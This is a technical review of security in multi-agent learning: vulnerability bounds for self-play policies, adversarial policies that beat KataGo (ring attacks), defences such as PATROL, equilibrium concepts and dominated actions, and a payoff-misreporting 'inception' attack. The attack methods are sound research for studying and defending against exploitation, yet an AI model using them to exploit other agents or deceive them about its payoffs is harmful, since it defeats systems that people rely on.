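MacQueen and Wright's Offense-Defense game has three players, here called a victim and two rivals. The victim either relaxes or defends. Each rival attacks either the victim or the other rival. A rival who attacks a relaxed victim takes β from it, while a victim who defends always gets 0. If one rival attacks the other and the other attacks the victim, the first takes β from the second. If the rivals attack each other, their attacks cancel out.

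These are the total payoffs when the victim relaxes:

| First rival attacks | Second rival attacks | Victim | First rival | Second rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Second rival** | **First rival** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Victim** | **First rival** | −β | 0 | β |
| **Second rival** | **Victim** | −β | β | 0 |
| **Victim** | **Victim** | −2β | β | β |

The top row is a Nash equilibrium. The victim gains nothing by defending, since nobody is attacking it. If one rival attacks the victim, it takes β but loses β to the other rival, so it gains nothing either. If both rivals attack the victim, each gains β and the victim loses 2β.

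Relaxing is never better than defending in this game, so a cautious victim could avoid the problem by always defending. But if the victim had to pay the rivals a small fee to defend, it would strictly prefer to relax while the rivals fought each other. The top row would still be an equilibrium, and the rivals could still take 2β.

A CCE has the same weakness as a Nash equilibrium, because both rule out only deviations that are made by one player at a time and benefit that player. An attacker who controls several accounts, vehicles or trading agents can change all their policies at once. Even a single rival can lower the victim's payoff by β without lowering its own, and an attacker who wants to cause harm may do so.

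### Subgame stability

A list of policies is γ-subgame stable if each pair of policies in it is a γ-approximate Nash equilibrium of the two-player game between the players using them. The equilibrium in the Offense-Defense game is only β-subgame stable, because a rival playing against only the victim would gain β by attacking.

Subgame stability limits how much a coalition can lower its victim's payoff. Any constant-sum polymatrix game has an equivalent form in which each two-player game is also constant-sum. In each of these games, an opponent gains what the victim loses, so if the pair is γ-stable, the opponent can lower the victim's payoff by at most γ. The opponents affect the victim only through their two-player games with it, so all n − 1 of them together can lower its payoff by at most (n − 1)γ. In the Offense-Defense game, this limit is exactly 2β.

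Most games are not polymatrix games, but one can approximate them by the nearest constant-sum polymatrix game. Let δ be the largest error in any player's payoff. The victim's payoff before the opponents change course may be wrong by δ, and so may its payoff afterwards. The bound is therefore

Vulᵢ ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ.

Here γ must apply to every 2nδ-approximate Nash equilibrium of the polymatrix game, because an equilibrium of the original game may be only an approximate equilibrium of the polymatrix game. The bound then holds regardless of the opponents' goals or how they coordinate.

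Linear programs can find δ, and can find γ for a game that is exactly polymatrix, but they are practical only for small games. MacQueen and Wright therefore prove a version of the bound for opponents who also learned by self-play, that is, by playing against copies of themselves. This version requires a polymatrix game to approximate the real one well only for the policies that such training produces. In one of their examples, a card game fits no polymatrix game until they remove the option of folding a good card, and then it fits one exactly. The restricted bound does not cover an attacker who folds good cards on purpose.

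### Poker and Hanabi experiments

MacQueen and Wright tested the restricted bound on three-player Leduc poker, which has eight cards, two rounds of betting, one private card per player and one public card. They trained policies with CFR+, a faster variant of counterfactual regret minimisation, using 1,000 iterations from a random starting point. They did this 900 times and divided the results into 30 groups of 30.

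For each group, they used gradient descent to construct a constant-sum polymatrix game, adjusting its payoffs to match the real payoffs when players from different training runs met and to leave each pair of policies close to equilibrium. On average, δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, so the bound was about 0.026.

They then measured vulnerability by playing the policies in each group against one another. The bound held for these opponents and was fairly tight, at 1.89 to 3.05 times the largest vulnerability measured in each group and 2.51 times on average.

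However, the opponents were not very different. MacQueen and Wright measured the difference between two lists of policies by comparing how often they produced each possible course of a game, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The largest difference within any group was 0.26. No opponent trained specifically to exploit the policies, and no two opponents formed a coalition. The experiment helps explain why self-play can work well in poker among similarly trained players, but it does not measure security against an attacker.

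The policies were also close to a Nash equilibrium, since no player could gain more than 0.013 by deviating alone. Earlier researchers had found a possible gain of 0.130 after 100 million iterations of ordinary CFR and concluded that CFR did not work well in this game. MacQueen and Wright found a possible gain of at most 0.017 after only 10,000 iterations. But small gains from deviating alone do not rule out a joint attack like the one that succeeds in the Offense-Defense game.

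The second experiment used a tiny version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. One player sees which of two hands the dealer has dealt and sends one of two signals. Everyone earns 1 if the other two players both guess the hand correctly, and 0 otherwise. Either signal can stand for either hand, and different training runs settled on different conventions. When players from incompatible runs played together, they failed completely, so the vulnerability was about 1.

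The bound was also about 1, but only because the approximation contained no information. The fitted game gave every player a payoff of 0.5 whatever happened, so δ was 0.5 and γ was about 0. MacQueen and Wright's summary that both numbers were much higher than in poker is therefore wrong about γ. A vulnerability bound of 1 is also trivial when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

### Attacks on agents trained by self-play

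In two-player zero-sum games, the guarantee holds against every attacker, but only if ε is small. Large neural networks trained by self-play usually have no useful bound on ε. An attacker that wins more often than it could against an equilibrium policy shows directly that the victim's policy is far from equilibrium.

The humanoid robots that Gleave and colleagues defeated in 2019 played below human level, so poor training might have explained their weakness. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, was a harder test because it plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced the attack on KataGo, training an attacker against a frozen copy of the program. The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too early and won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead.

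After the researchers blocked that trick, a new attacker learned to make KataGo form a large ring of stones, which it then captured. The attacker won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, and 72% when KataGo used 10 million. It was otherwise weak and lost to human amateurs. A maximin player that took each colour equally often would win at least half its games on average against any opponent, counting draws as half.

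Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to its self-play games. The researchers themselves trained a victim through nine rounds of attack and defence, and built another Go program with a transformer, a different type of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each victim:

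| Defence | Attack | Victim's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ring positions, December 2023** | Makes the victim give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| **Ring positions, December 2023** | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| **Ring positions, May 2024** | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| **Nine rounds** | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| **Nine rounds** | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
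| **Nine rounds** | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| **Transformer** | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and more search helped in some cases. But attackers needed far less computation than their victims. The attacker that made KataGo give away stones used 6% as much, and the separately trained one in the table used less than 5%. A human expert could also carry out several of the attacks.

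Each victim in the nine-round series learned to beat the attackers it had already faced, usually more than 95% of the time with 256 search steps. But the final victim still lost to small variations on the ring that would be no harder for a human to handle. In game-theoretic terms, training gave the victim low regret against a short list of opponents, which implies little about how it would do against others.

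The transformer result suggests that the type of network is not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a copy of the agent may never explore the positions where both are weak. This fits the bound of V − ε₁ − ε₂. If the training opponent misses a winning attack, its regret is high, so the victim's apparent success in training guarantees little.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, obtained a more encouraging result with a network that alternates transformer and convolutional layers. It reduced the estimated probability that a ring attack would succeed from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, they measured this on 24 games from the original attack and did not train an attacker against the new network. KataGo trained on ring positions also resisted the original attacker, until new attackers adapted to it.

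### Defences that aim for an equilibrium

*PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that aims directly for an equilibrium, unlike retraining a victim against known attackers. The method keeps several policies for each player, two in most of the experiments. In every round, it matches each policy with the strongest opponent among those it has kept and improves the policy against that opponent. At the end, it selects the strongest policy for each player.

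Guo and colleagues state that the method converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, with an error that comes from estimating payoffs. They support this by showing that updated policies do better against the opponents chosen before the update. This improvement does not guarantee convergence, because the new policies may have different weaknesses. For example, two players of matching pennies who keep switching to a best response improve in this sense every round but cycle forever.

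The method can also stop at a point that is not an equilibrium, as it does in one of Guo and colleagues' own test games. The first player picks x to minimise x³ − 9x² − 2y²x³, and the second picks y to maximise it, with both numbers between −50 and 50. The method settled at x = 6 and y = 0, which they call the Nash equilibrium. The expression equals −108 there, but the first player could lower it to −147,500 by choosing x = −50. The point is stable only against small changes, and an attacker may make large ones.

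The method still did better than self-play in experiments. In the video game StarCraft II, its first-player policy won 76% of games against a self-play opponent, while the self-play first-player policy won 26% against the method's opponent. New attackers also won less often against its policies than against those from self-play, although the difference was small in a contest between ant-like robots. None of the attackers did better on average than the opponent that had trained alongside the victim.

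But an attacker's failure is weaker evidence than its success. In the nine-round Go series, three of the attackers did poorly against the victims they trained on, but the ninth attacker later beat all those victims. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three attackers had got stuck in training and that their victims were no more robust than the others.

Even an exact equilibrium does not guarantee a high win rate. In the game where a runner must pass a blocker, Guo and colleagues trained a policy for each player, and one player won only 24% of games against the other. If these policies were an equilibrium, 24% would be the highest win rate that player could guarantee. Guo and colleagues' guarantee also does not extend to games with more than two players or to turn-based games such as Go.

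Liu and colleagues aim only for a robust victim. A Nash equilibrium would also make the attacker hard to exploit, which a defender does not need. In each round of their basic method, the attacker learns a full best response to the current victim, and the victim then makes one small improvement against it. Because best responses take a lot of computation, a faster version updates both players at once but lets the attacker learn much more quickly, so the victim always faces an attacker that has nearly adapted to it.

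They prove that, on average over training, the victim's worst-case payoff comes within any chosen error τ of the best possible. The version that needs less computation achieves this with step sizes proportional to τ⁸ for the victim and τ⁴ for the attacker. Ignoring constants, for an error of 0.1 the attacker must learn 10,000 times as fast as the victim. The number of rounds is polynomial in the number of states and actions, among other things. The proof assumes that the policies store a separate probability for every action in every state, which large neural networks do not do, and that the starting states adequately cover the states that matter later.

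In Kuhn poker, a game small enough to compute exact best responses, the basic method produced the least exploitable victims. The version that needs less computation came close when the attacker learned fast enough. In simulated sumo wrestling, new attackers scored lower against victims trained this way than against victims from self-play or from training at equal speeds. This was true whether the attackers controlled the opponent 100%, 70% or 30% of the time.

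Liu and colleagues note that their model can also handle coalitions by treating all the agents an attacker controls as a single opponent whose payoff is the opposite of the victim's. A victim trained against such an opponent would learn to defend in the Offense-Defense game. Liu and colleagues leave open how to handle several independent attackers with their own goals.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

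More recent tests suggest that algorithms designed to find equilibria are not necessarily harder to exploit in practice. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) introduces software that computes exact exploitability in five large games, so the paper's results do not depend on how well an attacker trains. Over more than 7,000 training runs, deep-learning methods based on CFR and other equilibrium-finding algorithms did no better than general-purpose policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy towards higher rewards.

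Self-play can reduce exploitability considerably. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained attackers against saved versions of an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bidding game with hidden information. Attackers earned about 1.0 per round against a version trained for 10,000 steps and steadily less against later versions. These figures are lower bounds on exploitability, because a better attacker might have earned more.

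Results were much worse in the fighting game Street Fighter. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests in which a new attacker trained against each finished agent until the attacker stopped improving. Against agents that had learned independently, attackers won 96% of matches when the agent was on the left and 91% when it was on the right. Against agents from league training, which uses a varied population of opponents, they won 94% on both sides. Attackers won more than half their matches against agents from every method tested. Training against a population was not enough to make agents robust in this game, although Tseng and colleagues had suggested that it might make Go programs more robust.

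Another remedy is to start some training games from positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches, as KataGo's developer did with rings. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) found that this helps agents reach low exploitability on a fixed computing budget in games that are hard to explore. In games with hidden information, it can also bias the equilibrium they learn, so the paper adds a correction. In *GPT-Red* (2026), language models that trained alongside an improving attacker also became steadily better at resisting malicious instructions in held-out tests.

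Defences for two-player zero-sum games may not carry over to other settings. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacks a victim through a third agent that is neither its partner nor its opponent. The paper notes that Guo and colleagues' defence does not apply here, and reports that simple retraining against the attacker does not protect the victim well.

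In cooperative games, preparing for the worst case can prevent an agent from learning anything useful. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tested ordinary adversarial training in a version of a game called STORM in which agents cannot react to what their partners do. The resulting agent scored 0 in training and against every type of attacker. A hostile partner can refuse to cooperate, and then every policy the agent might try earns the same score. The paper avoids this problem by limiting attackers to policies that would be sensible alongside some partner. Agents trained against these attackers in the same version of STORM were more robust, but a real saboteur might use policies that the limit excludes.

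## Does a coarse correlated equilibrium still exclude dominated actions?

Many attack analyses rule out some of a player's actions in advance, usually the strictly dominated ones, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. Assuming a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) only partly justifies this. If a player has a strictly dominant action, one that is better than all its others whatever the other players do, it takes that action in every CCE. Otherwise, it may play strictly dominated actions in a CCE, and some CCEs consist entirely of such actions. Several papers confuse the guarantee that a player takes a strictly dominant action with a guarantee that it avoids dominated ones.

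### When a player has a dominant action

Suppose action d earns player i at least ι more than any of its other actions, whatever the other players do, where ι is above 0. In an ε-approximate CCE, the player can gain at most ε by always playing d:

Σ σ(a) [uᵢ(d, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)] ≤ ε.

Combinations in which the player plays d add nothing to this sum, and each of the others adds at least ι times its probability. If p is the total probability that the player plays an action other than d, then ιp ≤ ε, so p is at most ε/ι. In an exact CCE, ε is 0, so the player plays d with certainty.

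In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting beats cooperating by at least 1, so in a 0.05-approximate CCE each player cooperates at most 5% of the time. This bound cannot be improved in general, because if the column player always defects and the row player cooperates with probability 0.05, the row player would gain exactly 0.05 by always defecting.

The proof uses only player i's condition. A victim whose average regret is at most ε therefore plays its dominant action in all but at most a fraction ε/ι of the rounds, even if the attacker does not try to keep its regret low.

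In a two-player game, once one player is certain to play d, the other must play a best response to d. If there is only one best response, the game has only one CCE. In an approximate CCE, the first player's small errors loosen the bound on the second player's errors. In the false game from the example by McMahan and colleagues, Right appears to earn the attacker 1 more than Left, so in an ε-approximate CCE the attacker plays Left with probability at most ε. By switching to Up, the victim would gain 1 whenever it would have played Down against Right and lose 1 whenever it would have played Down against Left. The probability of the first case can exceed that of the second by at most ε, and the second has probability at most ε, so the victim plays Down with probability at most 3ε.

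Excluding an action requires that it be strictly dominated. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is never worse than any other bid and is sometimes better. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, studied two Hedge learners that value an item at 1 and 0.5. They proved that the first learner eventually always wins, while the second keeps spreading its bids between 0 and 0.5 because all those bids lose. In their simulation, the winner paid about 0.27 on average instead of 0.5. A user who values the item at 0.4 can exploit this by telling their bidding program that the item is worth 1.

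### A pointless fee

Suppose two players each choose A or B, and each earns 1 if their letters match. Each player can also pay a fee of 0.25, which buys nothing. These are the row player's payoffs, and the column player's are symmetric:

| | A | A with fee | B | B with fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **A with fee** | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **B with fee** | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

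Both actions with a fee are strictly dominated, since choosing the same letter without the fee always earns 0.25 more. Suppose a mediator tosses a coin and tells both players to play either "A with fee" or "B with fee". Each player earns 0.75 by obeying. A player who instead always plays A or always plays B matches only half the time, earning 0.5 on average without the fee and 0.25 with it. No fixed action beats obeying, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though both players use a dominated action every time.

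The result does not contradict the earlier proof, because neither player has a dominant action. A is better against A, and B is better against B. A player would gain by following the mediator's letter and skipping the fee, but the definition of a CCE does not cover that deviation. A player who deviates must give up the mediator's advice altogether, and so loses 0.5 to save a fee of 0.25.

In *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (2012), Viossat and Zapechelnyuk give this example in general form and show that it works for any fee up to ½. They also cite an earlier example in Moulin and Vial's 1978 paper.

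A CCE can survive even when repeated elimination of dominated actions leaves only one outcome. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk describe such a game, in which both players always receive the same payoff. The following payoffs have the same property:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| **B** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **C** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

C is always worse than B. Once both players rule out C, B is always worse than A, so only A remains and both players earn 4. Now suppose a mediator chooses (A, A), (B, B) and (C, C) with probability ⅓ each. Both players earn 2 on average. If one player follows the mediator, the other would still earn 2 by always playing A or always playing B, and 0 by always playing C, so this is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though it includes the dominated action C.

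### Correlated equilibria and zero-sum games

A CE rules out these outcomes because a player can choose its deviation after seeing its recommendation. In the fee example, replacing "A with fee" by A gains 0.25 in half the rounds, or 0.125 on average. More generally, suppose a player uses dominated actions with total probability p, and each has an alternative that beats it by at least ι. Switching to those alternatives gains the player at least ιp, so p is at most ε/ι in an ε-approximate CE. Like the bound for dominant actions, this one depends only on the player's own equilibrium condition.

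Every CCE of a two-player zero-sum game also excludes dominated actions, because its marginal policies form a Nash equilibrium. Let x and y be the marginal policies and v the row player's payoff in the CCE. By the earlier inequalities, no row earns more than v against y, and x earns at least v against every column. Every row that x uses must therefore earn exactly v against y. A dominated row earns strictly less against y than some alternative, which earns at most v, so x cannot use the dominated row.

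For an ε-approximate CCE, the same inequalities imply that x earns at least v − ε against y and that no row earns more than v + ε. A row that earns at least ι less than its alternative therefore earns at most v + ε − ι, so x plays such rows with total probability at most 2ε/ι. In a constant-sum polymatrix game with n players, the bound is nε/ι, because the marginals are an nε-approximate Nash equilibrium.

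Unlike the CE bound, the zero-sum bound requires both players to have low regret. Suppose the row player in matching pennies can pay the column player a pointless fee of 0.25, and the column player deliberately loses every round while the row player alternates between heads and tails. If the row player pays the fee every round, it still earns 0.75 per round. Playing only heads or only tails without paying would have averaged 0, so the row player has low regret despite always paying.

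### Dominance in Markov games

In a Markov game, an action is dominant in a state if it is better than the others once later rewards are included. Defecting may increase a player's immediate reward but reduce their later rewards by more, as in the earlier example where mutual cooperation led to a game of chicken.

If the equilibrium condition applies only from the starting state, a player may plan to play a dominated action in a state that play never reaches. Suppose an attacker can stay out or enter. Staying out ends the game and gives each player a payoff of 1. If the attacker enters, the victim can accept, which gives each player 2, or fight, which gives each player 0. Accepting is strictly dominant for the victim once the attacker has entered. But if the victim plans to fight and the attacker stays out, neither gains by deviating alone, so this is a CCE from the starting state. If the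 equilibrium must also hold after the attacker enters, the victim has to accept and the attacker prefers to enter.

Checking for profitable deviations from every state still does not always exclude dominated actions. Suppose two players first decide whether to pay 0.25 for nothing, and then play the matching game with a mediator who tosses a coin. If both pay and then obey the mediator, each earns 0.75. A player who deviates from the start saves the fee but must also give up all later recommendations, so it matches only half the time and earns 0.5. At the second step, obeying earns 1 and deviating earns 0.5. Neither player gains by deviating from either state, yet both pay the fee in a state they always reach.

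The dominance result holds in every state if the analyst applies the CCE condition to each one-step game separately, holding later play fixed. A player who skips the fee then still expects to earn 1 at the next step, so paying is no longer an equilibrium. Backward induction imposes this condition. If the condition holds with an error of ε in some state, the probability of not playing the dominant action there is again at most ε/ι.

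### Conflicting claims in the literature

McMahan and colleagues assume that rational players never use strictly dominated strategies, and claim in a footnote that the same is true of the marginal policies of a CCE. The fee example refutes the footnote, since each player's marginal policy pays the fee every time. Their misinformation attack needs only the weaker claim, because the attacker's false payoffs make one of its own actions strictly dominant. The attacker therefore plays that action in every CCE of a one-step game, but extending the argument to a Markov game requires the CCE condition to hold in each one-step game.

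MacQueen and Wright similarly claim that learners with no external regret play strictly dominated strategies with vanishing probability, and conclude that these learners converge to CCEs without such strategies. This is true of some algorithms but not of no-regret learners in general. As Kolumbus and Nisan note, for every CCE there are no-regret algorithms that converge to it. Under these algorithms, each player follows a fixed schedule of actions as long as the others do, and switches to an ordinary no-regret algorithm if anyone deviates.

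The mistake affects how MacQueen and Wright describe the policies a learner produces, but not their bound on vulnerability, which applies to any such policies. They remove the option of folding a good card from one of their examples because it is dominated. But a plan to fold good cards is not strictly dominated, because it does no worse than a plan to keep them if the dealer always gives the player the bad card. They also cite a result that counterfactual regret minimisation rarely plays dominated actions, which better supports removing the option when the agents train with that method.

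*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem also arises in congestion games, where the cost of using a resource depends on how many players use it. Researchers often use CCEs to analyse these games because even the worst CCE has a limited total cost. With the linear costs the paper considers, that total is at most 2.5 times the lowest possible.

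In their example, two players choose between two resources. A resource costs 1 for a player who uses it alone and 2 each if both use it. A player can also incur an extra cost of f, below ½, for no benefit. A mediator randomly assigns the players to different resources and tells both to incur the extra cost. Each player then has a cost of 1 + f. A player who ignored the mediator and always used the same resource would have an average cost of at least 1.5, so neither gains by doing so. This is therefore a CCE in which both players always use dominated actions. Their total cost is less than 1.5 times the lowest possible, so the limit of 2.5 still holds.

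Piliouras and colleagues then construct learners that reach this outcome as fast as any no-regret guarantee could require. Each learner stores a two-round schedule and the costs it should observe. It follows the schedule while the observed costs match and switches permanently to a standard algorithm if they don't. When both learners follow their schedules, their average regret after T rounds is at most a constant divided by T. Against an arbitrary opponent, a learner's average regret still shrinks at a rate of 1/√T. Neither learner needs access to the other's payoffs.

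These learners show that an analyst who knows only that a victim has low external regret cannot rule out that it will end up paying pointless fees. They are artificial, because somebody has to give them matching schedules in advance, so they do not show that ordinary algorithms will do the same.

A stricter regret test does not necessarily exclude dominated actions. *Equilibria in Repeated Games under No-Regret with Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) studies learners that must do as well as the best sequence of actions with a limited number of changes, instead of the best single action, and proves that they can still approximate every CCE. In the fee example, the players can switch between A and B every round, which is more often than the comparison sequence is allowed to change.

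### Algorithms that avoid dominated actions

The most direct remedy is to use a learner with low swap regret. If its average swap regret is at most ε, it plays dominated actions in at most a fraction ε/ι of the rounds, whatever its opponents do. For a learner built by combining copies of Hedge, the bound on swap regret grows with the number of actions. Piliouras and colleagues report that newer methods avoid this growth but need a number of rounds exponential in 1/ε.

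Play may never settle down even when players have low swap regret. Piliouras and colleagues give an example with six players who have two actions each. When the players start from particular symmetric policies, their swap regret vanishes but their policies move chaotically. In the paper's simulations, tiny asymmetries led to repeating cycles instead.

Several common algorithms avoid strictly dominated actions even though their general guarantee covers only external regret. Under Hedge with learning rate η, the probability of playing an action that is dominated by a margin of at least ι is at most e^(−ηιt) after t rounds. In the fee example with η = 0.01, a learner pays the fee with probability below 1% after 2,000 rounds, whatever its opponent does.

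Regret matching, another standard algorithm, chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their positive regrets. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk explain why it and related algorithms drop dominated actions. If one action always beats another by at least ι, the better action's regret is at least ι higher. Once the player's largest regret is below ι, the worse action has negative regret and the algorithm stops choosing it.

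This argument does not specify what the player should do when none of its regrets is positive, as in the CCE where both players always pay the fee. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk have the player repeat a fixed action in that case. If that action is dominated, the regret for the better alternative eventually becomes positive, and the player then follows the usual rule.

Kolumbus and Nisan use a broader, previously defined class of algorithms called mean-based learners. In a game of T rounds, such a learner plays an action with probability at most γ whenever the action's total past payoff is more than γT below another's, where γ is a small number that approaches 0 as T grows. A strictly dominated action falls this far behind after at most γT/ι rounds, so the learner plays it in at most a fraction γ/ι + γ of all rounds on average. For γ = 0.01 and the fee of 0.25, this bound is 5%.

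Kolumbus and Nisan call a CCE co-undominated if no player uses an action that is weakly dominated against the actions the other player uses. An action is weakly dominated if some alternative does at least as well against all of those actions and better against at least one. They prove that if two mean-based, regret-minimising learners converge to a joint distribution, that distribution is a co-undominated CCE, but the theorem does not guarantee convergence.

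Their main example is a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Suppose two bidders value an item at 1, bid in steps of 0.01 and break ties at random. If they always make the same bid, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 with probability ¼ each, they earn about 0.271 each. The best fixed bid, 0.47, earns 0.265, so this is a CCE, and the seller receives only 0.4575 on average. But bidding 0.01 is better than bidding 0 when the opponent bids 0, and no worse against its other bids, so the CCE is not co-undominated. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if mean-based learners converge in this auction, the price approaches the lower of the two bidders' values, which is 1 in this example, to within about one bid step.

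A co-undominated CCE need not be a CE. In rock-paper-scissors, the equal mix of the three ties is a CCE but not a CE, and it is co-undominated because each action beats one that the opponent sometimes plays. Conversely, a CE may include a weakly dominated action if the mediator recommends it only when the action that dominates it would earn the same.

### Gradient learners and semicoarse equilibria

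Ahunbay and Bichler note that neither projected gradient ascent nor Hedge with a decreasing learning rate is mean-based. Gradient ascent may keep playing strictly dominated actions, but Hedge still drops them if its learning rate falls like 1/√t, because the gap between the weights keeps widening.

Suppose a gradient learner with a step size of 0.01 plays the fee game against an opponent who alternates between 400 rounds of A and 400 rounds of B. After each switch to A, both A and "A with fee" earn more than B, so the learner moves towards both at once and gives up the fee only later. If we treat the steps as continuous, the learner pays the fee about 14% of the time for as long as the opponent keeps switching. It earns about 0.75 on average, more than the 0.5 it would earn by always playing the same letter, so it has no external regret.

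Semicoarse equilibria, which describe the average play of gradient learners, also allow dominated actions. Piliouras and colleagues prove this with a game in which each player chooses A, C or a worse version of A. Each player gets 1 if both choose C or both choose a version of A, and 0 otherwise. Choosing the worse version of A always lowers a player's payoff by 0.2. The mediator tells both players to play the same action, which is A with probability 0.4, C with probability 0.4 and the worse version of A with probability 0.2.

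A player would gain 0.04 on average by replacing the worse version of A with A, but no permitted deviation makes only this change. The player could swap the two versions, which would gain 0.04 when the mediator recommends the worse one and lose 0.08 when it recommends the better one. The player could also replace the worse version with a random choice between A and C, which would lose 0.06 overall because C would not match.

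Piliouras and colleagues go further in their conclusion, writing that such equilibria can consist entirely of dominated actions. Their theorem does not show this, and it is impossible if each action in use is dominated by some single action. A player who used a dominated action but never the action that dominates it could gain by swapping the two, without losing anything, so the player must also use the better action. Because the game is finite, repeating this argument leads to an action in use that no single action dominates. The original fee example, in which neither player ever skips the fee, therefore cannot be a semicoarse equilibrium.

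### Repeated elimination

An exact CE also excludes actions that become dominated only after players rule out other actions, but approximation errors can grow at each stage. In the game with payoffs of 4, 3 and −1 in its first row, an ε-approximate CE gives C a probability of at most ε for each player. Replacing B with A gains 1 unless the opponent plays C, when it loses 2, so this argument bounds the probability of B by 4ε. The bound may grow exponentially with the number of rounds of elimination.

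Actions that survive every round of elimination are called rationalizable, and a rationalizable CCE uses only these actions. Finding such an equilibrium is difficult when each player sees only the payoff of the action it took, because whether an action is dominated depends on how it does against every combination of the others' actions. With 20 players and two actions each, there are about a million combinations of all the players' actions.

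*Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2022) gave the first efficient algorithms for rationalizable CCEs and CEs in this setting. The number of samples they need is polynomial in every parameter, including the number of players, whereas for earlier algorithms it grew exponentially with the number of players. Their methods include coordinated exploration and learning rates that adapt during play. Because these algorithms are designed to remove dominated actions, we can infer little from them about a victim that uses an ordinary no-regret algorithm.

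### What players must believe

Robert Aumann showed in 1987 that a CE can follow from assumptions about how players reason, without a mediator. The players share a common prior, meaning that they all start with the same probabilities for everything that might happen. Each player has some private information and knows which action it is about to take. Whatever a player learns, it chooses an action that maximises its expected payoff.

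Whenever a player chooses an action b, b is at least as good as any alternative given what the player knows, so b is also at least as good on average over all the situations in which the player chooses it. This is the CE condition, where the joint distribution comes from the common prior. If the players have different priors, common knowledge that everyone is rational rules out only the actions that repeated elimination removes.

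Piliouras and colleagues cite another argument for CE. Brandl (2026) derives it as the only solution concept that satisfies a set of axioms, one of which is that adding copies of existing actions should make no difference.

A CCE requires only that players choose well once, before they receive their recommendations, and then keep to that choice. In the fee example, a player told to play "A with fee" knows that it could save 0.25 by skipping the fee, whatever the other player does. It would pay the fee only if it had already committed to following its recommendations, or if it were a learning algorithm that never evaluated skipping the fee when told to pay it.

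An analyst can therefore use a CCE to describe algorithms with low external regret without assuming that they reason about each action. But a victim who believes its opponent is rational can exclude dominated actions that a CCE allows. To predict that an opponent will avoid these actions, the analyst needs to know how the opponent's algorithm works or assume that the opponent reconsiders each action before taking it.

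## How can an attacker exploit a victim who assumes rational opponents?

A victim who expects its opponent to avoid dominated actions can predict that opponent's play only if it knows the opponent's payoffs. An attacker can exploit this by lying about its payoffs, which McMahan and colleagues call an inception attack. The attack doesn't change the victim's own payoffs, so it can work even on a victim who is certain of them.

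### Who knows what

As in the first section, the attacker knows both players' true rewards. The victim knows its own rewards but has only a report of the attacker's, which may be false. The game has a known last step, and both players know how their actions change the state.

The victim's belief set may contain a single attacker policy, or every policy if the victim is "secure" and ignores the report. If the victim assumes the attacker is rational, the set contains every policy the attacker might play in some solution of the reported game. The analyst chooses what counts as a solution, such as a Nash equilibrium.

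Let u₁(x, y) and u₂(x, y) be the true expected payoffs of the victim and the attacker when the victim plays x and the attacker plays y. The victim plays a policy x that maximises its lowest payoff u₁(x, y) over all y in the belief set. Several policies may do equally well, so let X be the set of them. The attacker knows the belief set, so it can work out X. It then plays a policy y that maximises its lowest payoff u₂(x, y) over all x in X. The attacker's advantage comes from being able to choose any y, including one that the victim has ruled out.

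McMahan and colleagues' example is the game from the first section, with the victim's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In McMahan and colleagues' published version, the false report overstates the attacker's payoff from Right as slightly more than 5 against Up and slightly more than 0 against Down. Right then appears to beat Left whatever the victim does, so the victim expects Right and plays Up, hoping to earn 1. The attacker instead plays Left and earns 5, and the victim earns 0.

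With an honest report, McMahan and colleagues put only Left in the belief set, although the attacker's Nash policies include every mixture that plays Left at least half the time. If the attacker mixes evenly, the victim earns ½ from either Up or Down, so no victim policy can guarantee more than ½. Every policy that plays Down at least half the time guarantees exactly ½. The attacker would earn up to 2.5 if the victim mixed evenly, but it is guaranteed nothing, because the victim may play Down every time.

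| Belief set | Victim's policy | Payoff the attacker can count on |
|---|---|---|
| **Left only** | Down | 0 |
| **Left at least half the time** | Down at least half the time | 0 |
| **Right only (after the lie)** | Up | 5 |
| **Every policy** | Up and Down equally often | 2.5 |

### Two linear programs

To compute these policies, McMahan and colleagues assume that the belief set consists of all mixtures of K base policies, y₁ to y_K. In a one-step game, the victim's problem is then a linear program. It chooses its action probabilities x and a number z to maximise z, subject to

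u₁(x, yₖ) ≥ z for every k.

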